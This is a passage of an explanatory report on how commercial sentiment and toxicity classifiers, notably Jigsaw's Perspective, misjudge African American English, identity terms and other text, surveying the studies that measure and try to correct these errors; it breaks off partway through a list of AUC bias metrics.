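# Errors of commercial sentiment and toxicity classifiers on dialect, identity terms, sarcasm and non-English text

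## What sentiment and toxicity classifiers do and how their errors are counted

Sentiment analysis automatically labels text as positive, negative or neutral, often with a score. A toxicity classifier scores how rude, abusive or hateful people are likely to find a text. Companies run sentiment analysis on reviews, surveys and social media posts to learn what customers think of them. Publishers and platforms use toxicity classifiers to decide which comments to hide or send to a moderator. Many of these organizations use a commercial API, a vendor's service that takes in text and returns scores without showing the model behind them.

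Sentiment and toxicity classifiers make more mistakes on some kinds of text than on others. Toxicity classifiers tend to over-flag African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many, but not all, Black Americans use. They also tend to flag harmless sentences that contain an identity term, a word that names a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "deaf". Both kinds of classifier also have difficulty with sarcasm and with languages other than English.

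Sentiment and toxicity are easy to confuse. A sentiment score describes the writer's attitude, while a toxicity score estimates how readers will take the text. "They cancelled my flight and I cried at the gate" is negative but harmless, whereas "So glad those people are finally leaving our town" sounds cheerful but is hostile. Sentiment scores are also coarse. Google Cloud's *Natural Language API Basics* explains that its service returns the same "negative" for anger and sadness. Hate speech is narrower than toxicity because it attacks people for a characteristic such as race or religion, yet many of the datasets that researchers use to test toxicity classifiers are labelled for hate speech.

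### From post to action

AWS's *Trust and safety*, the documentation for the moderation features of Amazon's text-analysis service, Comprehend, uses the comment "You are so obtuse" as its worked example. When a website sends the comment to the service, the software needs the comment's language. Comprehend requires the customer to state it, and toxicity detection accepts only English. Perspective, the toxicity classifier of Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, detects the language itself if the customer does not give one. It then picks a model to match, and returns an error if detection fails or the language is unsupported, according to Google's technical specification. Language detection can fail. Microsoft's *Transparency note for Language Detection* says that the company's detector may not recognise some dialects and does not support Chinese or Arabic typed in Latin letters.

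Comprehend scores text from 0 to 1 in each category, and gives "You are so obtuse" 0.92 for insult, less than 0.001 for profanity and 0.72 for toxicity overall. Each score is the model's confidence that the text belongs in the category, not a measure of how severe the text is. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* gives the example that "The robot punched me" might get a higher score for violence than "The robot slashed me up", although a reader might think the second more violent. Google's sentiment service returns a score from -1 to 1 and a "magnitude", the total amount of emotion in the text, so that a customer can tell a review full of praise and complaint from one with no feeling. Microsoft's returns confidences for positive, neutral and negative that add up to 1, and by default the highest becomes the label.

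The customer turns the score into a decision by applying a threshold, the score above which it treats a text as toxic or negative. With a threshold of 0.7 the obtuse comment counts as toxic, and with 0.8 it does not. Vendors let customers set the threshold themselves. Google Cloud, for instance, suggests that a customer might start by treating any score above 0.25 as clearly positive, then lower the threshold to 0.15 after looking at its own data.

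Customers also choose what to do with a high-scoring comment. An early version of Coral, comment software for news sites, applied a default threshold of 0.8 to Perspective's scores. According to Coral's *Toxic Comments*, a commenter whose comment scored above the threshold saw a warning and could rewrite it, and if the new version still scored too high, the software held it for a moderator. Disqus, another comment system, tagged high-scoring comments in the moderators' panel so that moderators could deal with them sooner. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, notes that sites can also delete a post, put it behind an age barrier or stop recommending it. The same wrong score can therefore lead to a warning on one site and a deleted post on another. Jigsaw discouraged customers from fully automating the decision.

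### Word lists, trained classifiers and prompted models

The oldest method is a word list. In sentiment analysis, "great" adds a point and "awful" subtracts one; in moderation, the system holds back a comment that contains a listed swear word. Before Disqus added Perspective's scores, moderators on the platform relied on restricted words and user reports, according to Disqus' *Detect and Manage Toxic Content with the Toxicity Mod Filter*. Anyone can inspect a list and see why it caught a post. But a simple list gives a word the same value wherever it occurs, so it cannot distinguish a slur used to insult a stranger from a reclaimed slur, which members of the targeted group use among themselves in a friendly, neutral or defiant sense.

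A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. The software adjusts its internal weights until its scores match the labels, then uses the patterns it has learned to score new text. Some of those patterns are coincidences in the training examples. If "gay" appears mostly in abusive comments, the word alone will raise a score. The choice of examples also limits which kinds of text the model can score well. Microsoft trained its sentiment model on product and service reviews. Its *Transparency note for Sentiment Analysis* says that "strong" in "Shafali was a strong leader" may not register as praise, because reviewers seldom use the word that way. Microsoft also expects lower accuracy on sarcasm and on dialects that are scarce in those reviews.

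The newest method is to give a large language model the post and a written instruction, such as "flag insults aimed at other members, but allow swearing". A forum can then change its definition of toxicity by editing the instruction. Discourse, which makes forum software, planned to move to this method because its trained toxicity models suited brand-owned forums with no tolerance for rudeness but flagged too many posts in more relaxed communities. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a critical history of the Perspective toxicity classifier, points out that the definition now depends on whoever writes the prompt.

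It is often hard to tell from the outside which method a product uses. Google Cloud's *Natural Language release notes* record that in August 2023 a preview version of its sentiment analysis moved to a model based on PaLM, Google's large language model at the time. A customer who reads only the scores would see no direct sign of the switch.

### Counting the errors

Researchers count errors by comparing a classifier's decisions with labels that people gave the same texts. Suppose human readers judge 20 of 100 posts toxic and 80 harmless, and a classifier scores all 100. The table gives invented but plausible results at three thresholds.

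| Threshold | Toxic posts caught | Toxic posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | Harmless posts left alone | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 2 | 16 | 64 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 14 | 6 | 4 | 76 | 5% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 80 | 0% | 60% |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier wrongly flags, which is 4 out of 80 at a threshold of 0.7. The false negative rate is the share of toxic posts that it misses, which is 6 out of 20 at the same threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. The classifier is the same in all three rows, so the choice between them depends on which mistake the customer minds more. The two rates work the same way for sentiment, with "negative" in place of "toxic". Microsoft advises a company that wants to catch every possible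 complaint to lower its threshold for negative sentiment and accept reading some reviews that are not complaints.

Many of a classifier's flags can be wrong even when its false positive rate is low. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags 34 posts, and 16 of those, nearly half, are harmless, although the false positive rate is only 20%. The share of wrong flags grows as toxic posts become rarer. If only 2 posts in 100 were toxic and both error rates stayed the same, about nine flags in ten would be wrong.

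Researchers often report a third number, the AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example (here, a toxic post) scores above a randomly chosen negative one (a harmless post); 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 100 posts make 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. The table shows only which band each score falls in, but if pairs within the same band count as half right, the total is 1,452 out of 1,600, an AUC of about 0.91. The calculation doesn't use a threshold, which makes AUC useful for comparing models but a poor guide to what users will experience. When Hartmann and colleagues ran Perspective on ToxiGen, a set of largely machine-written sentences in which the hate is mostly implicit, the AUC was fairly high, at 0.83. But at the threshold in use, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones.

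Overall rates can also hide whom the errors affect. If 10 of the 80 harmless posts mention gay people, and 3 of the 4 harmless posts flagged at 0.7 are among those 10, the false positive rate is 30% for posts that mention gay people and 1.4% for the rest, but 5% overall. Much of the evidence on dialect and identity terms comes from comparisons like this one.

All these figures are calculated as if the human labels were correct, which is doubtful for toxicity. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. The same flag may therefore count as correct or as a false positive, depending on which group labeled the comment.

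### The main products

Several services in the published studies have since been renamed or are being phased out. Google Cloud's service, now sold as Natural Language AI, scores sentiment and has a separate function that scores text for toxicity and 15 other categories. Amazon Comprehend also detects both sentiment and toxicity. Amazon has closed some of Comprehend's features to new customers, but according to AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change*, sentiment and toxicity detection are not affected.

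Microsoft offers sentiment analysis and content moderation through separate services. Sentiment analysis is part of what Microsoft now calls Azure Language in Foundry Tools, and the company will retire the feature on 31 March 2029. Microsoft deprecated its older moderation service, Azure Content Moderator, in February 2024 and will retire it on 15 March 2027. The replacement, Azure AI Content Safety, grades sexual, violent, hateful and self-harm content by severity and handles many languages, whereas the older service's classifiers made yes-or-no decisions in English only, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*.

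OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free and scores text in thirteen fixed categories. Customers can call it by a name that always points to the latest model, so the model they use may change.

Social listening tools collect public mentions of a brand, label the sentiment of each and show the customer a trend line. A brand manager using such a tool may never see a threshold or an individual score.

### Perspective

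Much of the research depends on Perspective, a toxicity classifier that Jigsaw launched in 2017 after collaborating with Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make a participant leave the conversation. The free service scores toxicity and several narrower attributes, including insult, threat and identity attack, in 18 languages.

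The training labels do not quite match the published definition of toxicity. Under that definition, a comment must be both rude and likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues observe in their history that labellers could mark a comment toxic on either ground alone. Hartmann and colleagues add that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike real comment sections. Coral's documentation gave "80%" as the meaning of a 0.8 score, which would be wrong on an ordinary news site.

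By 2021 Perspective was nonetheless handling 500 million requests a day, and the *New York Times* and Vox Media had built it into their comment systems. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's head of engineering said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic used it to test the output of language models and to filter harmful text out of training data. Hartmann and colleagues counted 241 research papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 evaluated it and 140 used it as a measuring instrument or filter, so its errors could affect their findings about other subjects.

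Perspective will be available only until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and weaker demand for a standalone tool as reasons, and offers customers no direct help in switching to another tool.

### Why the evidence is lopsided

Researchers know far more about errors in toxicity scores than in sentiment scores, in large part because Jigsaw gave them a free tool, released training data and ran a public competition on its own model's bias against identity terms. Researchers work mostly with models they can download, which they can inspect and query without limit. With a commercial API, they can only send text and record the output, sometimes at one query per second. Hartmann and colleagues found little earlier work on commercial moderation services beyond Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint.

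Published error rates support only limited conclusions. An error rate from a research model shows that a given kind of training data can produce a fault, but a vendor may have reduced or worsened that fault in its product. A fault found in toxicity classifiers is a reason to test sentiment classifiers for it, but does not show that they share it, since the two learn from different labels. Perspective has a long record of documented faults, but no comparable body of evidence exists for the closed services, so it cannot be ranked below them on that basis. Results also go out of date. The 2025 audit ran its tests between March and August 2024, and its figures for Microsoft describe Content Moderator, not the service that replaced it.

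## African American English

African American English (AAE) has grammatical rules that standard American English lacks. Habitual "be" marks something that happens regularly, so "I be at the office by 7:30" means the speaker is usually there by then. Negative concord repeats the negative through the sentence, as in "He don't want no teacher yelling at him". Speakers can also leave out the copula, the form of "be" that links a subject to what follows, as in "They walking too fast". Harris, Halevy and colleagues give these examples in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (2022). Online, AAE writers often spell words as they sound, with "den" for "then" or "iont" for "I don't".

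Two uses of the word "ass" cause particular trouble for classifiers. In "I divorced his ass", it works as a pronoun ("I divorced him"), and in "some random-ass bar" it only adds emphasis. Both examples come from *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance et al., 2025), a study of emotion-detection software. The word isn't an insult in either example, but a classifier may score both as hostile if the word appeared mostly in insults in its training data.

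### Posts mistaken for other languages

Some AAE posts never reach the classifier because many systems first discard any post they don't identify as English. Blodgett and O'Connor's *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) reports that langid.py, a popular open-source language detector, labelled the post "Bored af den my phone finna die!!" as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. "Finna" means "about to".

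To test detectors, Blodgett and O'Connor needed thousands of AAE tweets. Twitter does not record dialect, so they inferred it from location. In earlier work with the linguist Lisa Green, they had matched tweets from 2013 with census figures for the neighbourhoods they came from, and trained a model to learn which words were associated with each population. A tweet counted as AAE-like if the model attributed more than 80% of its words to the vocabulary of Black neighbourhoods. They selected "white-aligned" tweets in the same way. Most later studies use this collection of 59.2 million tweets, so they share its weaknesses.

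Blodgett and O'Connor then tested four detectors on 20,000 tweets, matching the two groups for length. Nearly all the tweets were in English, so a perfect detector would score close to 100% on both groups.

| Detector | AAE-like, up to 5 words | White-aligned, up to 5 words | AAE-like, over 15 words | White-aligned, over 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0% | 70.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% |
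| IBM Watson | 62.8% | 77.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6% | 94.2% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Twitter's own tags | 54.0% | 73.7% | 98.5% | 95.1% |

Three of the four detectors had their widest gap in the shortest tweets, and 41.7% of AAE-like tweets had five words or fewer. Blodgett and O'Connor calculated that an opinion researcher who kept only the tweets that Twitter tagged as English would undercount short AAE-like opinions by 27% relative to white-aligned ones. The total would omit these opinions even if every sentiment score were correct. IBM, Microsoft and Twitter were using these detectors in live services, so this is direct evidence about products, though it dates from 2017.

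### How labels turn into errors

Posts identified as English go to a classifier trained on labels from people who often do not speak AAE. These labelers may misjudge phrases such as "You're a fool." Dorn and colleagues point out that white readers may take it as an insult, but among African Americans it often signals banter.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues examined two Twitter datasets commonly used to train classifiers. Paid online workers had labeled tweets in the first as hate speech, offensive or neither, and tweets in the second as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. In both datasets, the more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labeled toxic. The correlation was 0.42 for "offensive" in the first and 0.35 for "abusive" in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

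Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on held-out tweets. The first classifier marked 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE-like tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the non-offensive white-aligned ones. The second marked 26.0% of the harmless AAE-like tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of the harmless white-aligned ones. It also missed more of the white-aligned tweets that workers had labeled hateful, abusive or spam, marking 30.5% of them as harmless, compared with 4.2% of the AAE-like ones.

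The first dataset came from a Twitter search for terms on a hate-speech word list, and 83% of the resulting tweets were labeled toxic, so the figure of 46.3% does not describe ordinary posts. When Sap and colleagues ran the same classifier on tweets not selected by keyword, it still rated AAE-like tweets about twice as likely to be offensive as white-aligned tweets, with average probabilities of 38.7% and 18.5%.

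Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found similar results in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019). They trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. They chose a simple model that only counts words and short phrases because they expected the bias to come from the data. The classifier trained on the "offensive" dataset flagged 17.3% of AAE-like tweets and 6.5% of white-aligned ones. All five classifiers put AAE-like tweets in at least one abusive category more often than white-aligned ones, and each classifier's largest gap was between 1.4 and 2.7 times. The only significant exception was one classifier's "racism" category, which it assigned to 0.3% of white-aligned tweets and 0.1% of AAE-like ones.

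Commercial products had the same fault as these research models. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%.

The fault persisted after 2019. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, an open model trained on comments from Jigsaw's public competition. Its average toxicity score was 0.279 for 10,000 AAE-like tweets and 0.148 for 10,000 white-aligned ones. The median AAE-like tweet scored only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets accounts for most of the difference. A moderator would see these tweets, since only high scores cross a threshold.

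### Telling annotators about the dialect

A correlation between AAE and toxic labels does not show that the labels are wrong, so Sap and colleagues ran an experiment on the labelling. They had three separate groups of online workers relabel 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third was asked to consider the tweeter's likely race.

Workers given no extra information said that an AAE-like tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of cases. The share fell to 33.1% among workers who were told the tweet's dialect and to 30.1% among those prompted to think about race. Workers were less likely to say that a tweet offended them personally. They said so in 26.9% of cases without extra information, 23.2% with the dialect and 18.0% with the race prompt, and only the drop to 18.0% was statistically significant on this question.

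The tweets were identical in every condition, so their wording cannot explain the change. But the experiment does not prove that the more lenient labels were correct. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Annotators' own attitudes also affect the labels. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a later study by Sap and others, compared toxicity ratings with the raters' answers to a questionnaire about racist beliefs. According to a summary in the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), raters who scored higher on racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A company that uses the majority vote of a few annotators may therefore get different training data depending on whom it hires.

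### Anger where there is none

These labelling studies all concern toxicity. The most detailed evidence on a task close to sentiment analysis comes from emotion detection, which labels text with emotions such as anger, joy or sadness. Sentiment services generally count anger as negative, so software that mislabels a post as angry could well give it an undeserved negative score too.

Dorn and colleagues collected 2.7 million tweets sent from Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014. They scored each tweet for "dialect density", an average of automated checks for features such as habitual "be", missing copulas and AAE slang. Twelve people then labelled the emotions in a sample of 875 tweets, about half of them dense in AAE. Three of the labellers were African American speakers of AAE, and the other nine did not speak it. The researchers treated only the AAE speakers' labels as correct for the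 AAE-dense tweets, and everyone's labels as correct for the rest.

SpanEmo, an emotion classifier popular with researchers, wrongly detected anger in 25% of non-angry tweets that used little AAE and 60% of those that used it heavily.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model that the researchers prompted to name the emotions, was more accurate overall. Its false positive rate for anger averaged 12%, but was 2.8 times as high on AAE-heavy tweets as on the rest. For disgust, the false positive rate was 2.9 times as high. The model also missed joy four times as often in AAE-heavy tweets. A sentiment product with similar errors could miss praise from AAE speakers as well as report complaints they didn't make. Adding worked examples or step-by-step explanations to the prompt barely changed the model's overall accuracy.

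These differences did not arise because the AAE speakers saw little emotion in the tweets. They marked more emotion than the other labellers in both kinds of tweet, except that the others saw more disgust in AAE-heavy tweets. On joy, anger and disgust, the models agreed more closely with the labellers who did not speak AAE.

Dorn and colleagues also ran several models on the full collection of 2.7 million tweets. Predicted anger rose with a neighbourhood's share of African American residents (median correlation across the models 0.27) and fell with its share of white residents (-0.51). The corresponding correlations for joy were -0.10 and 0.27. A map of the city's mood based on these predictions would therefore tend to show Black neighbourhoods as angrier. Nobody labelled the full collection by hand, so it is unclear from the correlations how much of the predicted anger was false. The comparison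 also left out GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers could afford to run on only 2,500 tweets.

The study's most important reference labels, those for AAE-heavy tweets, came from only three people, and about a quarter of those tweets had a label from only one of them. The AAE speakers agreed well with one another about anger but less well about other emotions. The tweets are more than a decade old and come from one county. SpanEmo's rates also depend on a very low threshold, since an emotion counted as present if its score was 0.05 or higher. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false positives in both groups and perhaps a different gap between them.

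### Tests of sentiment tools

In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024), Resende, Nery and colleagues tested the sentiment tools VADER and TextBlob, which rely on word lists and rules, and Flair, a trained classifier. For comparison, they also tested Perspective and two versions of Detoxify, an open-source toxicity model. They scored tweets, subtitles of YouTube film reviews and interview transcripts. They measured AAE by counting expressions from *Black Talk*, a dictionary with more than 1,800 entries.

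One of their examples is "All my friends on the porch and never in the house". They rewrote it with AAE spellings and the n-word in place of "friends". Flair's sentiment score, on a scale from -1 to 1, fell from 0.98 to -0.73, and Perspective's toxicity score rose from 0.24 to 0.79. VADER and TextBlob gave both versions a zero. In another pair, "I can't forget you" became "Cant fuhgit you", with no slur. Flair still scored it strongly positive, at 0.91, while Perspective's score rose from 0.04 to 0.24.

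The word lists look fairer in these examples because their rules don't account for AAE. A dialect word that isn't on a list can't count against a text, but any praise or complaint it expresses also goes undetected.

Resende and colleagues tested whether more AAE expressions were associated with worse scores across the full datasets, after controlling for swearing, grammar and other linguistic features. Perspective's toxicity scores rose with AAE expressions in all three kinds of text. Among the sentiment tools, VADER's negative scores rose slightly with AAE expressions in tweets and film reviews, Flair's scores became more negative only in the interviews, and TextBlob showed no significant effect.

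The researchers also looked for pairs of sentences with similar meanings but scores at opposite extremes. Among 243 such pairs from the interviews, the worse-scoring sentence contained more AAE expressions in 77% of cases and fewer in 12%. For the film reviews, the figures were 48% and 37%. These figures combine all six tools, so they do not show results for sentiment alone.

Another weakness is the measure of AAE. The dictionary's expressions appeared about once per sentence in both collections of interviews, one with African American speakers and one with white speakers in Ohio. Other Americans must therefore use many of these "AAE expressions" too, and the regression may partly reflect informal speech in general.

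### The same post in two dialects

A cleaner test gives the software two versions of the same post that differ only in dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) did this with 17,479 AAE-like tweets. The researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite each tweet in standard English, then asked six open-weight (downloadable) language models to label both versions as positive, negative or neutral.

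The label changed between the AAE tweet and its standard English version in 15% of pairs for Gemma 3, the most consistent model, and in 53% for Llama 3.1 70B, the least consistent. Some of these changes reflect unstable labeling, since Llama often gave different labels to the original tweet and a version translated back into AAE from standard English. Among tweets that kept the same label in both AAE versions and whose back-translation AAE speakers judged natural, 13% to 48% of labels still changed in standard English.

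The paper reports the direction of label changes only for Twitter-RoBERTa, a widely available sentiment classifier that the researchers used to check their translations. Twitter-RoBERTa gave both versions the same label in 81% of pairs. It gave the AAE version the more negative label in 2,154 pairs and the more positive label in 1,091.

This two-to-one imbalance is the most direct evidence that a sentiment classifier scores AAE more negatively than equivalent standard English. However, rewriting that softened swearing or anger would produce the same imbalance. Three native AAE speakers checked 2,000 of the pairs, and in about 91% of cases all three agreed on whether the rewriting had preserved sentiment and meaning.

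None of these sentiment and emotion tests included the services that Google Cloud, Amazon and Microsoft sell, so they cannot show whether those products have the same bias.

### Swearing or grammar?

Harris and colleagues tried to find out which features of AAE trigger toxicity classifiers. They trained two models on the datasets Sap and colleagues had used, then ran the models on 50,000 tweets that were very likely to be AAE. They then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 tweets with milder words of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass" or "man" for the n-word.

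| Classification | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (first model) | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Abusive (second model) | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Hateful (second model) | 27.9% | 5.5% |

The biggest change was in the most serious category. For example, the first model labelled a tweet containing "ain't none wrong with yo ass" as hate speech, but labelled it normal once "butt" had replaced "ass". When the researchers checked 50 reworded tweets by hand, only 78% had lost all their swearing and kept their meaning. Some of the remaining flags may therefore be due to swear words that the software missed.

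To test the effect of grammar, Harris and colleagues searched the 50,000 tweets for phrases such as "he be", "finna" and "don't never". The first model marked 28.5% of all the tweets as offensive, and 25% to 29% of those in each of four grammatical categories. Harris and colleagues concluded that these categories made little difference.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds because all 50,000 tweets were AAE-like. The study compared tweets that contained a listed phrase with tweets that mostly did not, and many of the latter would have had other AAE features. The category that includes negative concord had only 138 tweets. Harris and colleagues themselves recommend comparing AAE sentences directly with the same sentences in standard English.

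Grammar does affect language models in a different task. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* measured how strongly each model preferred to continue a post in standard English rather than AAE. In all six models, the preference was strongest when the post contained constructions such as "ain't nobody". This does not show that the same constructions change sentiment labels, which the paper did not break down by feature.

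Swearing is probably the main trigger for toxicity classifiers, but it does not explain all their errors on AAE. Resende and colleagues repeated their analysis without utterances containing any of 363 listed swear words, and their results did not change significantly. Dorn and colleagues found that the n-word and "ass" were more closely tied to emotion labels from models and from people who did not speak AAE than to those from AAE speakers, who still gave these words some weight.

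### Are the AAE posts simply ruder?

If AAE samples contain more real hostility, a fair classifier should flag more of them. They do contain more of the words that trigger classifiers. In the tweets that Davidson and colleagues used, a common form of the n-word appeared in 2.25% of the AAE-like tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. "Bitch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%, respectively.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Harris and colleagues explain that the "offensive" category in the first of Sap and colleagues' datasets can include any post with profanity, hostile or not. By that standard, a classifier that labels a cheerful post full of swearing as offensive is correct. The error occurs when a platform treats that label as evidence of abuse.

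Several prominent comparisons cannot rule out a real difference in average toxicity between dialects. Sap and colleagues ran their classifiers on unlabelled tweets and assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. They said that testing this assumption would take deep knowledge of each community's norms. Ghimire treated all 20,000 tweets in his sample as harmless, so any abusive tweet that was flagged counted as a false positive.

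Real differences in language probably account for part of the gap in flagging rates, but three studies suggest that a substantial part is error. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same keyword, the gap became smaller in most cases but did not disappear. They had expected the n-word to be more hostile in white-aligned tweets, so a good classifier should have flagged those more often. Sap and colleagues' false positive rates of 46.3% and 9.0% count only tweets that human labellers had not called offensive, so they do not depend on the two dialects being equally polite. Those labellers already leaned towards calling AAE offensive, and the classifier went further. The judgements in Dorn and colleagues' study came from AAE speakers themselves.

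Some people who use AAE online are not Black, and a model that learned to identify AAE from neighbourhood vocabulary can select tweets that have little to do with dialect. The model gave a 90% AAE score to one entry in Ghimire's AAE sample that consists only of "Smh" ("shaking my head"). Selecting tweets with the most distinctive vocabulary probably also makes the gap look larger than it is for a typical Black user.

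Sap and colleagues checked whether the gap depended on inferring dialect by using 5.4 million tweets from people who had reported their race in a survey. The classifier trained on the "offensive" dataset was 1.5 times as likely to call a tweet offensive if its author was African American. The ratio was more than two for inferred dialect, so the gap was smaller but still present with self-reported race. The survey participants' tweets had no human toxicity labels, so the check does not show how many of the flags were wrong.

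### Attempts to fix the problem

The simplest remedy is to tell annotators about dialect. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, this cut the share of "could offend someone" answers by about a fifth, and mentioning race cut it by nearly 30%. They did not measure how much fairer a classifier trained on the new labels would be. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) cautions that such prompts can sometimes strengthen annotators' biases.

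Companies could instead hire annotators who speak AAE. Dorn and colleagues used labels from such annotators to test models but did not train a model on them, so it is still unknown how much the labels would improve a finished product.

Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to correct labels automatically. According to *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, they gave GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, a few examples and had it convert AAE-like tweets into white-aligned English, which could then help correct the original tweets' labels. They also tried training the classifier alongside a second model that learns to predict toxicity from dialect, so that the main classifier gains less from doing the same. Harris and colleagues report that, in this study, cleaning up the training data reduced bias against AAE more than common debiasing techniques did.

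*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) argues that a model can learn and amplify an accidental link between AAE and abuse even from perfectly labelled data. It proposes adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict a post's dialect from the classifier's internal representation of the post. The classifier is trained to detect abuse while making the dialect as hard as possible to predict.

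One of the two Detoxify models that Resende and colleagues tested is an "unbiased" version. Its makers describe it as less biased, but they may have been addressing a problem other than dialect bias. Its scores were significantly linked to AAE expressions in the film reviews and interviews, but not in the tweets. It gave the AAE version of the porch sentence a toxicity score of 0.68, slightly higher than the ordinary version's 0.61.

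Training on more varied text has brought small gains. Dorn and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with Latimer, a language model built on GPT and further trained on folk tales, oral histories and community publications. Latimer's false positive rate for anger was 2.6 times as high on AAE-heavy tweets as on others, compared with 2.8 times for GPT-4o-mini. The ratio for disgust was 2.3 for Latimer and 2.9 for GPT-4o-mini, and the ratio for how often they missed joy was 3.5 and 4.0. Latimer was slightly less accurate overall.

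The largest measured improvement in sentiment labels comes from changing a model's internal activity while it runs. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* compared how each model represented AAE and standard versions of the same text, then used the difference to shift the model's internal state towards AAE. The share of pairs that received the same sentiment label rose by 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. For Microsoft's Phi-4, it rose from 74% to 86%. Extra training and an alternative way of generating text added at most 5 points, and instructions in the prompt were also less effective than the internal change. Two matching labels can both be wrong, and even after the change no model gave matching labels to more than 86% of pairs. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so customers of a commercial API cannot use it.

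## Identity terms and reclaimed slurs

Toxicity classifiers also make mistakes on standard English when a post names a group that people often insult. Jigsaw's early models gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. Dixon, Li and colleagues traced the error to the training data and tried to correct it in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017).

### How a group name becomes a warning sign

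Jigsaw had trained the models on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 10,000 of every 100,000 comments were toxic, roughly the proportion in Jigsaw's test data, "gay" would appear in 500 of the 100,000, 300 toxic and 200 harmless. The table shows the same calculation for other words, using the frequencies that Dixon and colleagues published.

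| Word | Toxic comments with the word | Harmless comments with the word | Share that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| queer | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| homosexual | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| muslim | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| black | 70 | 530 | 12% |
| atheist | 9 | 91 | 9% |

A random comment has a 10% chance of being toxic, but a comment containing "gay" has a 60% chance. The classifier therefore learns to give comments containing "gay" a higher toxicity score, even though the word isn't an insult. Other words can outweigh it in a long comment, but those in "I am a gay man" carry almost no information about toxicity, so "gay" largely determines the score.

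Jigsaw's models could use context, so they could in principle have learned that "gay" is hostile in some phrases and neutral in others. But a model learns that distinction only if its training data contains enough harmless uses to correct it when it over-generalizes. Short harmless uses were especially scarce because toxic comments tended to be short.

If a site deletes comments with high toxicity scores, people will find it harder to discuss gay topics there. But Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators check every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" might appear sooner and other comments later.

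### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues corrected the imbalance by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words. For each word, they added enough passages to lower the share of toxic examples among those containing it to the average for comments of similar length. They assumed the passages were non-toxic, and a check of 1,000 confirmed this for 99.5%.

They tested the result on 77,000 sentences made from templates, half harmless (such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything") and half toxic (such as "I hate all [identity]"). For each of about 50 identity terms, they measured how far the false positive rate was from the overall rate, then added up the gaps. The total, which has no natural unit, fell by 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94. When they added 4,620 random Wikipedia passages instead, it rose slightly, to 77.72, so the improvement came from the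 choice of examples rather than the amount of data.

The fix barely reduced accuracy on ordinary comments, where the AUC fell from 0.960 to 0.959. But most of the unevenness remained, and the method only helps with words that somebody thought to put on the list.

### Three ways to calculate AUC

The false positive rates in that test depend on a threshold. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed measures that do without one. They divide the test comments into those that mention a group (the "subgroup") and the rest (the "background"), then calculate AUC on different pairings:

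- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and harmless comments that mention the group. A low value means the model cannot tell them apart.
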